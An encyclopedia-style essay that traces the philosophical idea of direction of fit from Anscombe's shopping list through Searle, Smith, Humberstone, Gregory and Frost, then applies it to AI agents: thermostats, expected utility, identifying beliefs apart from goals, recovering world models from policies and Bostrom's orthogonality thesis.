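# Direction of fit and the difference between beliefs and goals in AI agents

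## Anscombe's shopping list and Searle's two directions of fit

Direction of fit is a term from the philosophy of mind and language for a difference between two kinds of mental state. A belief ought to match the world, so if the two differ, the belief should change. If a desire or an intention differs from the world, the world should change instead. Philosophers call the first mind-to-world fit and the second world-to-mind fit. The distinction matters in debates about what moves people to act, and writers on artificial intelligence use it to separate what a system predicts from what its choices are directed at.

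Ana looks at a grey sky and believes that it will rain tomorrow. Tom, whose garden is dry, wants it to rain tomorrow. Both states are about the same proposition, that it will rain tomorrow, which philosophers call their content. If it rains, Ana's belief is true and Tom gets what he wanted. Content therefore cannot be what makes one state a belief and the other a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

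Intention has the same direction of fit as desire, but satisfying it requires more. A desire for a glass of water is satisfied however the water arrives. As Mikhail Kissine explains in *Direction of Fit* (2007), an intention to lift one's arm must itself cause the movement, so it fails if someone else lifts the arm with a rope and pulley.

### The shopper and the detective

Most discussions of direction of fit go back to a story in section 32 of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list. The list expresses an intention if he wrote it himself and has the role of an order if his wife gave it to him, but Anscombe holds that its relation to what he buys is the same either way. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither man makes a mistake, the two lists will match.

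If the shopper has "butter" on his list but comes home with margarine, and his wife points this out, he would hardly change "butter" to "margarine" on the list. In Anscombe's words, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and the detective should correct it.

This comes from how each man uses his sheet. The shopper uses the list to decide what goes into the basket, while the detective uses the basket to decide what goes on the list. The words themselves don't account for it, because both sheets have "butter" on them and disagree with the same basket in the same way. Anscombe adds the condition that the disagreement alone must constitute the mistake. A shopping list can be bad in other ways. If the household had plenty of butter and no milk, the wife's list was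 a poor plan rather than an inaccurate report.

In the sections just before the shopping list, Anscombe asks how people can say what they are doing without looking to see, and whether that leaves two things to know, one's intention and what is actually taking place. From the list she goes on to ask whether there is such a thing as "practical knowledge" in the ancient and medieval sense. She was not trying to classify mental states. She contrasts a record with an intention or an order, and the passage contains neither the word "desire" nor the phrase "direction of fit", though she discusses wanting at length later in the book. Kim Frost, in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012), denies that she held any theory of direction of fit. The absence of "desire" matters because a man who brings home margarine has made a mistake, while Tom, who wants rain and gets none, has not.

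### From Austin to Searle

The phrase "direction of fit" is older than Anscombe's story of the shopping list. J. L. Austin (1953) used it in *How to talk*, together with a second notion he called "onus of match", to distinguish several types of assertion in a very simple imagined speech situation. His direction of fit concerned whether a speaker fits a name to an item or an item to a name. A botanist may hold a flower and look for the right label, or hold the label "foxglove" and look for a flower that fits it. Either search ends in the assertion that this flower is a foxglove, which is wrong if the flower is something else. Austin's distinction therefore falls wholly within assertion, which later writers would place on the side of belief.

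John Searle connected the phrase "direction of fit" with Anscombe's shopping list in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, a paper on speech acts that he recalls writing in 1971. It was published in 1975 and reprinted in a 1979 collection of his essays. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, ordering or promising. Searle writes such acts as F(p), where p is the content and F is the force with which the speaker puts it forward. "You will leave by noon" can be a forecast or an order, with the same p but a different F. Searle lists twelve ways in which illocutionary acts can differ, and direction of fit is the second. The point of an assertion is to get the words to match the world (word-to-world fit), while the point of a promise or a request is to get the world to match the words (world-to-word fit).

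In Searle's retelling, the man goes to a supermarket with "beans, butter, bacon, and bread" on his list and buys pork chops instead of bacon. If the detective realises at home that he wrote "bacon" by mistake, he can correct his list by crossing the word out and writing "pork chops". The shopper can't correct his own mistake that way when his wife points it out. Anscombe mentions changing the list as a small joke about what nobody would do, while Searle uses it as a test for direction of fit.

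Searle admits that it would be elegant to build his whole classification of speech acts on direction of fit, but he could not do it. A promise and a request have the same direction of fit, yet a promise puts the speaker under an obligation, while a request is an attempt to get the hearer to act. Some speech acts also don't fit either direction alone. When a registrar with the proper authority declares a couple married, the words both represent them as married and make them so. Searle gives declarations of this kind a double direction of fit. He gives a null direction to cases such as apologising for being late, where the speaker takes the lateness for granted rather than reporting it or trying to bring it about. In a declaration, a single act settles both the words and the fact, so the double direction doesn't call for a separate correction to each. If a mismatch between a list and a basket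 called for changing both, the shopper would swap the margarine for butter while the detective changed "butter" to "margarine" on the list, and the two would disagree again.

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle extended direction of fit from speech acts to mental states. He had already observed that a speaker who states something expresses a belief, one who promises expresses an intention, and one who requests expresses a desire, even when the speaker is insincere. Regret and gladness, which presuppose that their content is true, have the null direction in his account, much as apologies do. Frost points out that the labels can mislead. "Mind-to-world" means that the mind has to fit the world, but a reader who takes it as a direction of causation will apply it to desires instead of beliefs, since desires are the states that work outwards from the mind.

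### Responsibility for fitting

In *Intentionality*, Searle explains direction of fit in terms of "responsibility for fitting". If a belief turns out to be wrong, the belief is at fault, not the world, and the believer can fix the problem by changing the belief. If an intention is not carried out or a desire is not fulfilled, the world is, "so to speak", at fault, and changing the intention or desire does not fix the problem in that way.

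Suppose the next day is dry. Ana gives up her belief that it would rain and has nothing left to correct. Tom could give up his desire too, but he would not have got what he wanted, and the garden would be as dry as before. The test gives the right result, but only because we already know what would count as putting matters right. Dropping either state ends the mismatch, and we call this a correction in Ana's case because we already take her belief to be at fault.

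Searle might not have minded this, since he treats direction of fit as a primitive notion, which explains other things but can't itself be analyzed further. Frost complains that Searle never tells us what kind of responsibility a belief or the world could bear, or what he means to qualify with "so to speak." I think most readers of the passage would want an answer, especially because so much of Searle's philosophy of mind and language depends on the term.

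In 1979, Mark Platts gave a fuller formulation that later authors quote almost as often. It says that beliefs aim at the true, that falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and that people should discard false beliefs. Desires aim at realisation, and if the world does not contain what someone desires, that is "not yet a failing in the desire". The world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires. The claim about desires needs that qualifier, unlike the claim about beliefs, because nobody thinks the world ought to supply whatever a burglar wants. David Sobel and David Copp, in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001), note that Platts does not endorse the view himself, and Frost reports his worry that all desires involve elements of belief. Tom's desire for rain, for example, plausibly involves the thought that rain would do the garden good, and that thought can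 be false. If every desire is like this, no desire has only world-to-mind fit.

### A false forecast and an unfulfilled desire

Kissine raises a harder problem for Searle, which the dry day illustrates. Ana's belief was false and Tom's desire went unfulfilled because the world did not develop as each of them had represented it. Why, then, is the belief at fault in Ana's case and the world in Tom's? The detective's list did not raise this problem because the purchases were already in the basket when he wrote them down, whereas a forecaster represents something that has not happened yet.

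Searle's other illustration does not help explain the difference. Cinderella in a shoe shop takes the size of her foot as given and looks for a shoe to fit it, whereas the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot. Tom likewise takes his desire as given and hopes for a day that fits it. Ana should take the day as given and fit her belief to it, but the day has not happened yet. Unless she is all-knowing, she too can only expect it to turn out as she has it in mind. The correction test does not fully explain the difference either. Kissine accepts that it describes what rational people do once they discover a mismatch, but he finds that it does not explain, without metaphor, how the two states differed.

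Anscombe had addressed a similar problem at the start of *Intention*, where she counts orders and expressions of intention as predictions, along with estimates of the future. Take one of Kissine's examples: "I won't be working here for long" may express a belief that the speaker will be fired or an intention to leave. Anscombe tells the two apart by the justification the speaker would give. Someone who expects to be fired can cite evidence, such as a row with the manager, while someone who means to resign can cite a reason for leaving. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy states her rule in terms of the question "Why?". When the question asks for a reason for acting, it applies to an intention but not to a mere prediction. We can use this rule without waiting to see what happens. It covers a speaker's own actions, so it doesn't directly apply to Tom's desire for rain, but we can still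 distinguish his desire from Ana's belief by what would justify each. The grey sky supports Ana's belief but gives Tom no reason to want rain. His reason is the dry garden, which is not evidence of rain.

Kissine's own solution also ties belief to something in the world, but through causes. A belief succeeds fully only if its object is as the belief presents it and the way that object is present to the mind caused the belief. Tomorrow's rain cannot cause a belief today, so a forecast of rain must be caused by something actual that either could bring the rain about or is an effect of something that could. The clouds Ana saw meet this condition. With an intention, the causation runs from the mind to the world, through the movements by which the agent carries it out. A desire has no causal condition, so any rain would satisfy Tom's. This is also why he can keep wanting what he knows he lacks.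 Someone who learns that the president of France dislikes oysters can no longer believe that the president likes them, but can still want it to be so.

This causal condition is more definite than talk of responsibility, but it does not remove the difficulty. A gambler who believes on a groundless hunch that it will rain still has a belief, though a poor one with no suitable cause. A belief therefore needs the causal link to succeed, but it can be a belief without it. We still have to explain why the condition applies to beliefs and not to desires, which is very close to the question we started with.

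Any definition has to be based either on what states tend to do or on what ought to change. Sobel and Copp call these the descriptive and normative readings. A dispositional account is descriptive. If the day is dry, Ana's belief that it rained tends to disappear, while Tom's desire for rain tends to persist and may send him out with a hose. On a normative account, Ana would be mistaken to keep insisting that it had rained, while Tom makes no mistake in still wishing that it had. Sobel and Copp take Anscombe's understanding to be normative, and the same goes for Searle's "responsibility" and Platts's "should".

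The normative and dispositional accounts agree about a reasonable person, because the states that ought to give way tend to do so. They differ over someone who clings to a belief against all the evidence. On the normative account, that state can still count as a belief, because its holder ought to give it up. A defender of the dispositional account has to find some hidden tendency to give way or deny that the state is a belief. But a defender of the normative account has to explain where the "ought" comes from, which Searle left as a primitive.

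## Attempts to define direction of fit and the objections to them

Michael Smith had to define direction of fit in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) because he used it as a premise, whereas Searle could leave it undefined. The Humean theory holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act, and that a separate desire must always be present. On this view, the belief that a building is on fire makes someone leave only if she also has a desire, such as the desire to stay alive.

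*The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (Law 2007) sets out the argument in four steps: (1) cognitive states, such as belief, have mind-to-world fit; (2) states that motivate have world-to-mind fit; (3) no single state could have both; (4) so no cognitive state motivates. Most critics attack the third step. A state with both directions of fit would be a "besire", a word that *A State of Besire* (2021) credits to J. E. J. Altham. The most likely candidates are moral judgements. A woman who judges that she ought to visit her sick father seems to hold a view that is true or false, and she also seems already inclined to go. Smith has to split her judgement into a belief and a separate desire, so he needs a definition of direction of fit that rules besires out.

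### Smith's dispositional account

Smith's best-known definition, from *The Moral Problem* (1994), concerns what happens when someone has "a perception with the content that not p". Her belief that p, if she has one, will then tend to vanish, but a desire for p will tend to persist and move her to bring p about. If Ana believes that the garden is wet and Tom wants it to be wet, seeing dry soil will tend to end her belief but not his desire. Law explains that Smith leaves "ought" out of the definition to avoid circularity, because he later uses belief and desire to analyse normative judgement.

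Smith uses the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not p" to avoid using belief to define belief. If we say that Ana perceives that the soil is dry, we imply that she believes it. She can have a perception with that content without believing it, since she might take it for an illusion. But then she has no reason to give up her old belief. Sobel and Copp give the example of an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

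They also offer stubborn believers as counterexamples to Smith's test. Fred is sure that it will not rain, even though he admits that the black clouds make it look as though it will. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance to the contrary would change his mind. Because their convictions withstand contrary appearances, Smith's test implies that Fred and Jim do not believe these things, and perhaps only wish that they were true.

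Smith's definition includes the words "tends to", so he can reply that a belief might tend to vanish even when something prevents it from vanishing. Sugar, likewise, is soluble even if a particular lump fails to dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. Law answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion. A teacher draws two parallel lines, measures them, finds them equal, and then adds the small strokes at the ends that make them look unequal. His belief that they are equal does not waver, and Law sees no reason to credit it with a blocked tendency to disappear. Smith could reply that the teacher's knowledge of the trick blocks the tendency, much as the sugar already in the water keeps the lump from dissolving. That seems right about the lines, but it doesn't resolve Jim's case, and it means that the definition now has to mention what the teacher believes about his own perception.

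Desires also pose a problem for Smith's account. Sue roots for the San Francisco 49ers while they are winning and loses interest once they start to lose. Smith's account requires her desire that they do well to persist when they are losing, but it disappears, even though she does want them to win while it lasts. Smith suggests elsewhere that a person's desire for something may show in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery for it. Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wants her team to beat its opponents, which could not be a lottery prize.

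They use these cases to pose a dilemma. If the perception that is supposed to drive out the belief is itself a belief, or entails one, the definition is circular. If it is a mere appearance, the definition gives the wrong results for drivers and stubborn believers. They also try a perception that its holder counts as evidence against p, but counting something as evidence already means believing something about it. Allowing any state with the content that not p doesn't help either. Settled contentment with never having seen Paris would tend to drive out the desire to see it, so the definition would classify that desire as a belief.

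How much the circularity matters depends on what Smith was trying to do. Sobel and Copp report that Lloyd Humberstone did not take Smith to be analysing the concept of belief, in which case Smith could use the concept freely. Sobel and Copp read Smith as trying to say what a desire is, which would make the circularity a serious fault.

### Room for besires

Even without the counterexamples, Smith's definition would not establish his third step. Frost counts three dispositions in the definition. A belief is disposed to vanish when its holder has a contrary perception, while a desire is disposed to persist despite one and to move its holder to act. No state can both vanish and persist in the same circumstances, but a state might move its holder to act until contrary evidence makes it vanish. For example, a runner's conviction that she will win might spur her on until she falls far behind and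 stops believing it. Smith's definition does not establish that the motivation comes from her desire to win, as a Humean will say, though perhaps it does.

*A State of Besire* proposes hope as a real example of a besire. A novelist who has sold twenty copies can hope for the Nobel Prize until the committee announces that someone else has won. When Brown's boss tells him that he will not get the pay rise he expected, he immediately stops believing that he will get it, but he may keep hoping that she will change her mind before his next pay cheque. Hope therefore gives way to conclusive evidence, as belief does, and survives strong but inconclusive evidence, as desire does. This test is flawed because ordinary beliefs also survive some contrary evidence. Ana's belief that it will rain may outlast one sunny forecast but not three, and that does not make it a besire.

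Smith answers that all such candidates can be analyzed as a belief and a desire. *A State of Besire* responds with an example of two people who each receive a lottery ticket, think a win possible but unlikely, and would like to win. Alex hopes to win and daydreams about the money, while Vera does not let herself hope. The example makes a good case that hope is more than a belief plus a desire. It is a weaker objection to the Humean theory, because Alex does want to win and Smith already counted hopes among the states that motivate. To refute him, a critic needs an example of a belief that motivates someone who has no such desire.

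### Humberstone's intentions about one's own states

Humberstone's *Direction of Fit* (1992) looks for the difference in what thinkers intend about their own states. Frost sets out his two formulas, in which B stands for believing and W for wanting:

Belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

Desire: Intend(p / Wp)

The stroke means "given that". Ana intends, given that the garden is not wet, not to believe that it is. Tom intends, given that he wants the garden wet, that it be wet. The stroke is not an ordinary "if". "If the garden is not wet, Ana does not believe that it is" is equivalent to "If Ana believes that the garden is wet, it is wet", because each rules out only the situation in which the garden is dry and Ana believes it is wet. An ordinary "if" would therefore let us rewrite the formula for belief in the same form as the formula for desire. The stroke prevents this by marking what the thinker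 takes as given. Ana takes the state of the garden as given and intends to adjust her belief, whereas Tom takes his want as given and intends to adjust the garden.

The formulas also offer a source for the "ought" that Searle and Platts left unexplained. On this account, a false belief is a mistake because it goes against something the believer herself intends. Humberstone considered replacing "intend" with "desire" or "value" but rejected both, since a false belief can be desirable or valuable. A patient who overrates her chances may do better after an operation and be glad that she overrates them, but her belief is still mistaken.

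"Intend" is too strong a word for desire, because people disown some of their desires. A man who feels a passing urge to kill someone out of curiosity, and is horrified by it, has the desire but no intention of fulfilling it. Humberstone admits that he needs a less committed word but does not supply one, and Frost mockingly calls the missing attitude "humberstention". Humberstone also concedes that his account involves a circularity, though he defends it against one version of the charge. An intention itself has world-to-mind fit, so anyone who wants to understand belief through his formula must already understand that direction of fit.

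Humberstone's account also has difficulty with animals and small children. A dog can believe that its bowl is full, but presumably neither a dog nor a small child has intentions about its own beliefs. Humberstone must therefore either deny that they have beliefs or accept that they have such intentions. Smith's dispositional account, whatever its other faults, applies easily to a dog.

### Gregory on reasons

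In *Changing direction on direction of fit*, Alex Gregory (2012) defines direction of fit in terms of reasons instead of intentions. Beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire: if p is not the case, a desire that p "gives you a subjective reason to make P the case". A subjective reason is roughly one that counts from the agent's own point of view. For example, a burglar who wants the silver has a subjective reason to take it, though nobody else has any reason to let him. Unlike Platts, who places the demand on the world, Gregory places it on the person who has the desire.

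The disowned urge to kill is still a problem for Gregory's definition. He must say that the urge gives the horrified man some reason to kill, even if other reasons far outweigh it, and many people will think it gives him none. Frost doubts that desires supply reasons simply by being desires. He finds this definition circular too, because it relies on the difference between reasons to believe and reasons to act, which direction of fit was supposed to explain.

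Sobel and Copp object to normative accounts more generally, arguing that a state is subject to certain norms because it is a belief, so the norms cannot make it a belief. They compare this to murder, which is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing. Their principle does not hold everywhere, since a chess piece is a bishop because of how the rules let players move it, whatever it looks like. But people made up the rules of chess, and a defender of the normative account would have to explain where the norms for belief come from. Gregory argues that his view escapes two of Sobel and Copp's objections.

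Normative accounts do not clearly exclude besires either. Law imagines that someone will pay you a vast sum if you can believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If you manage it, the evidence gives you reason to drop the belief and the money gives you reason to keep it. Because these are different kinds of reason, one state with one content can be subject to both without contradiction. The example removes an obstacle to besires, but the belief it describes is not a besire, because it gives you no reason to put pixies on the wall.

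Gregory later went further and argued that desires are beliefs. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* claims that wanting to do something is the same as believing that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning that something counts in its favour. On this view, if a man who has lost his scarf believes that he has reason to buy a new one, that belief is his desire to buy one. The belief should fit the facts about his reasons, and the world should fit the desire by his buying a scarf. Smith had called it incoherent for a state to have both directions of fit towards one proposition, but this state has each towards a different proposition: that he has reason to buy a scarf, and that he buys one. Humeans can still say that only desires motivate, and their opponents can say that some beliefs do.

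One obvious objection is that a smoker can know she has excellent reasons to quit and still carry on smoking. The paper answers that she does want to quit, but her desire fails to move her, just as beer can make people drunk but does not always do so. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* objects that Gregory makes desires more responsive to evidence than they are. Animals are also a problem for him, since a cat can want to go out without having any view about its reasons.

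### Frost's case against any theory

Frost thinks that this record of failure has a single cause. The opening chapter of his dissertation, an earlier version of his 2014 article *On the Very Idea of Direction of Fit*, argues that no theory of direction of fit can succeed, because the idea promises a symmetry that does not exist. Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, quote his description of desire's relation to the world as supposedly "the mirror image of the same" relation in belief. To deliver that, a theory needs one relation, "ought to fit", with two places in it:

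Belief: Ought-to-fit ⟨mind, world⟩

Desire: Ought-to-fit ⟨world, mind⟩

The definitions of the two directions of fit may differ only in the order of their two terms. Two terms can be put in only two orders, which would explain why there are exactly two directions. Smith's account fails this requirement because he gives belief one disposition and desire two.

Frost's first asymmetry concerns the kind of "ought" involved. The same kind has to apply to both beliefs and desires, and most candidates fail for at least one of them. It cannot be a moral "ought", because the world morally ought not to fit desires like the burglar's. It cannot rest on what is good for people or helps them survive, because false beliefs sometimes do both. It cannot rest on reasons or rationality either, because these already come in practical and theoretical kinds and so would presuppose the distinction. That leaves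 Frost with a bare standard of correctness, like the one set by a musical score. There is a correct way to play Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata, even for a pianist who has good reason to play it wrongly to make the audience laugh.

The second asymmetry is that every belief ought to be true, whereas the standard for actions applies only when there is an action to judge. Anscombe describes a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He may walk up and down the High Street all day without beginning to buy it, so there is no purchase to be correct or incorrect, and Anscombe would not call this a mistake in performance. The shopper who comes home with margarine is different because he has bought something, and it is the wrong thing.

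A defender might reply that the world is at fault because it contains no such purchase. Frost asks which part of the world that would be, and thinks the reply leads to a belief that absences are things in their own right. This is a persuasive objection to the idea that the world is at fault, but not to the idea that the desire is unsatisfied. The man's desire for shark tackle is unsatisfied because he has none, and this doesn't require any part of the world to be at fault.

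The third asymmetry concerns what the states are about. People believe that something is so, but they intend to do something, and "to buy butter" is not a proposition. We can give the intention a proposition as its content by rewriting it as an intention that I buy butter. But intentions then seem limited to the agent's own actions, while beliefs can be about anything. Lifting that restriction restores the symmetry, but it also lets someone have an intention that 2 + 2 = 4. This removes the link with action, which most theorists wanted direction of fit to explain.

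Frost thinks all three rest on a mistake about who has to meet the standard. Suppose he can no longer get into last year's jeans and complains that they ought to fit him. The complaint is petulant, because jeans cannot respond to anyone's wish that they fit. A false belief cannot correct itself either. The believer has to drop it, just as the agent has to do what she intended. So the agent's own action is what ought to fit her intention, and that action is not part of a world outside the mind.

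He takes this to be the point of Anscombe's two lists. A false belief is a state that falls short of a standard, and its counterpart is an event that falls short of one, such as buying margarine. The horrified man would make a mistake in performance only if he formed the intention to kill and then bungled the killing. Miracchi and Carter also reject the idea that acting is essentially making the world fit one's mind. They argue that purposeful activity is subject to norms in both directions.

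Frost's argument depends heavily on the demand for exact symmetry, which a defender can reject. *A State of Besire* mentions a mixed account, on which beliefs ought to be true while desires aim at their own fulfilment. Frost would object, fairly, that nothing then makes these two directions of the same thing, but the account may still be a good way to tell belief from desire. Smith suggests in a footnote that we could drop the metaphor and talk about whole packages of dispositions. Despite their criticism, Sobel and Copp think belief and desire may differ in many functional roles, including their roles in inference.

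In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer argues that direction of fit is a matter of how a state works in inference, and that being open to correction belongs to belief's aim of truth. Someone who assumes p for the sake of argument, or who pretends to be Harry Potter at a convention, need not change anything when p is false. Yet he can reason from p as a believer would, which nobody can do from a mere desire that p.

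A defender who gives up the symmetry can still tell Ana from Tom when they look at the dry soil, because she has something to correct and he has something to do. But the defender can no longer claim that no state could play both roles, so a Humean needs another argument against besires.

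## World models, goals and the orthogonality thesis

A household thermostat holds a temperature reading and a set point. Both may be 20, but the device uses them differently, much as a shopper with a grocery list and a detective recording what he buys use the word "butter" differently. If the room is at 16 degrees, a reading of 20 is wrong and someone should recalibrate the thermometer, whereas a set point of 20 is fine and the heater should come on.

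Smith's dispositional account suits such a machine best. When the room is cold, the set point stays the same and disposes the device to warm the room. His test for belief, whether a state gives way to a contrary perception, applies more loosely because a thermostat has no perception apart from the reading itself. A robot that corrects a stored map when its camera shows something different would meet the test properly. Humberstone's account would require the thermostat to have intentions about its own states, and Gregory's would require a cold room to give it a reason to act. Other normative accounts can apply if the "ought" comes from the people who built or use the thermostat.

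Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, count a thermostat as a very specialised agent, because they think it right to attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict that way. Their thermostat controls an air conditioner, and they say it wants only to switch the air conditioner on when the thermometer passes a threshold, not to make the room comfortable. If sunlight heats the thermometer, the cooling comes on even in a cool room. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests wiring a heating thermostat to an air conditioner. It would keep chilling a cold room, because it has no representation of what its output does. To keep succeeding after such changes, an agent would need a world model.

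### Expected utility

Decision theory gives an agent a world model explicitly. The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s|a)U(s)

Here s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s|a) is the probability the agent gives to s if it does a, and U(s) is how highly it ranks s. P belongs to the agent's world model, and U expresses its goal. In the standard picture, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out, the agent revises its probabilities by conditionalising on evidence, which means dropping the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescaling the rest. The agent does not revise what it ultimately cares about in response to evidence. A traveller who learns that the railway has cancelled her train still wants to get to work, and she stops wanting to run for the platform only because running will no longer get her there.

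P and U can even have the same mathematical form. Levine shows that a goal can be a probability distribution g over observations, if we give each observation x the utility log g(x). In his example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C puts on a coat when it is cold. The distribution is a goal rather than a forecast because the creature changes its temperature to fit g instead of revising g.

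Jebari and Lundborg think this difference limits what a machine can become. An agent can learn new beliefs by itself, because it can check them against the world. Someone can find out whether it is raining by looking out of the window, but that can't give them a desire for rain. A new desire has to come from a desire the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, wants to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. That desire can lead to a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to a desire to make paperclips, however good at chess AlphaZero becomes. A machine that wanted paperclips could acquire a desire to beat AlphaZero if it came to believe that winning would lead to more paperclips. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that a specialised machine can't turn itself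 into a general agent just by getting better at what it does.

Animals look like a counterexample, since general agents such as dogs evolved from much simpler ones. Jebari and Lundborg reply that natural selection acts on animals from outside, as a kind of programmer. That is fair, but it narrows their conclusion, because training is also an outside influence and might give a system broad desires that its developers never intended. They also assume that a derived desire stays tied to the desire it came from, which isn't always true in people. A man who first wanted money for what it would buy may end up wanting it for its own sake. We can't tell from direction of fit whether a machine could change in the same way.

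### Two agents with umbrellas

Beliefs and goals jointly produce choices, so different combinations of the two can lead to the same behavior. Suppose that agent A gives rain a probability of 0.2 and assigns a soaking a disutility of 10, while agent B gives rain a probability of 0.8 and assigns a soaking a disutility of 2.5. The expected disutility of going without an umbrella is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for A and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 for B. Both carry an umbrella whenever the disutility of carrying it is less than 2, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them make this choice, however many times they make it.

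A and B behave differently once both learn that rain is certain, because A will then put up with inconvenience of up to 10 from carrying an umbrella and B only up to 2.5. They should also bet differently, if money is worth the same to them wet or dry. A should pay up to 20p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and B up to 80p.

Both tests depend on assumptions about what the agents value. As *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains, if utilities can differ from one state of the world to another, any belief that gives every state some probability can represent the same preferences, as long as we rescale the utilities to compensate. To make B's preferences match A's throughout, we set B's utilities to a quarter of A's in the rain (0.2/0.8) and four times A's in the dry (0.8/0.2). A soaking then has a disutility of 2.5 for B, as before. But a pound in the rain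 is also worth only a quarter as much to B as to A, so B will pay no more than 20p for the ticket. Carrying an umbrella in the rain also bothers B a quarter as much, so when rain is certain, B will carry it in exactly the cases where A does.

Decision theorists usually avoid the problem by choosing the representation in which an outcome is worth the same in every state. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) calls this choice arbitrary and notes that such a representation often does not exist. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which an agent's utility is 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else. Any behaviour then maximises utility, and the agent needs no beliefs about the world.

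Changes in behaviour are just as ambiguous. The essay *utility functions and probabilities are entangled* imagines two billionaires, April and Autumn, who think that funding research on AI alignment has a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. That makes the research worth 100,000 lives in expectation, so they give to a malaria charity instead. Later, both come to value the research at a billion lives and switch to funding it. April switches because she now thinks the chance of success is 10%, while Autumn switches because her moral views have changed and she now thinks success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. An observer who saw only their donations couldn't tell which of them had changed her mind about the facts.

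### Recovering a world model when the goal is known

If we know that a soaking has a disutility of 10 for A, the threshold of 2 gives us A's probability of 0.2. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. Planning derives a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive the world model from the policy and the goal.

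Their agent receives a goal as an instruction and acts in an environment that it can observe completely. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The policy of an agent like this determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, and for n above 1 the error satisfies

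|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose we ask a robot to pull a lever that sometimes opens a door. It must pull the lever 100 times and get the door to open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, and its first action must commit it to one of these outcomes. A competent robot will pick the likelier one. If we vary the threshold of 30, the number at which the robot's choice flips tells us roughly how often the lever opens the door. When the true probability P is one half, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of P.

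The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can manage longer sequences. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at achieving immediate results even when nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals. This violated the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

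The theorem recovers the actual environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it. Levine describes a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone has a world model, but the model is false, so the drone fails at its deliveries and the theorem does not apply to it. Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's own model, true or false, if they assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. In both cases, they prove only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also assume the difference between world model and goal, since the agent receives its goal as a separate instruction.

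Even when an agent's goal is known, its behaviour in one setting may not show what it would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments in its training environment. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit the original data equally well but differ for the new patients. In one, the first treatment has an average benefit of 0.2 and the second 0.8, so an AI that has learned this model will choose the second. In the other, the benefits are 0.8 and 0.4, so the AI will choose the first. Its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned. In other cases Bellot and colleagues can prove that an agent will not choose a certain option, especially if the new circumstances were already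 common in training.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the demand for competence at every goal. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses by its current state alone, then for any δ between 0 and 1 it will fall short of the required success rate on some sufficiently long goal. So for such an agent we can't hold δ fixed and make the estimate as accurate as we like by increasing n. Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time instead, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well enough on these, with δ below one half, the error is at most

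1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With the numbers from the lever example, this is about 0.037, half the earlier figure, but it covers only the lever. Their certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent has learned about a lever only if we already understand that lever.

### Bostrom's argument

The expected-utility formula allows any U to go with any P. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes a similar claim about minds, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for complex goals, or an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might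 not stay intelligent for long.

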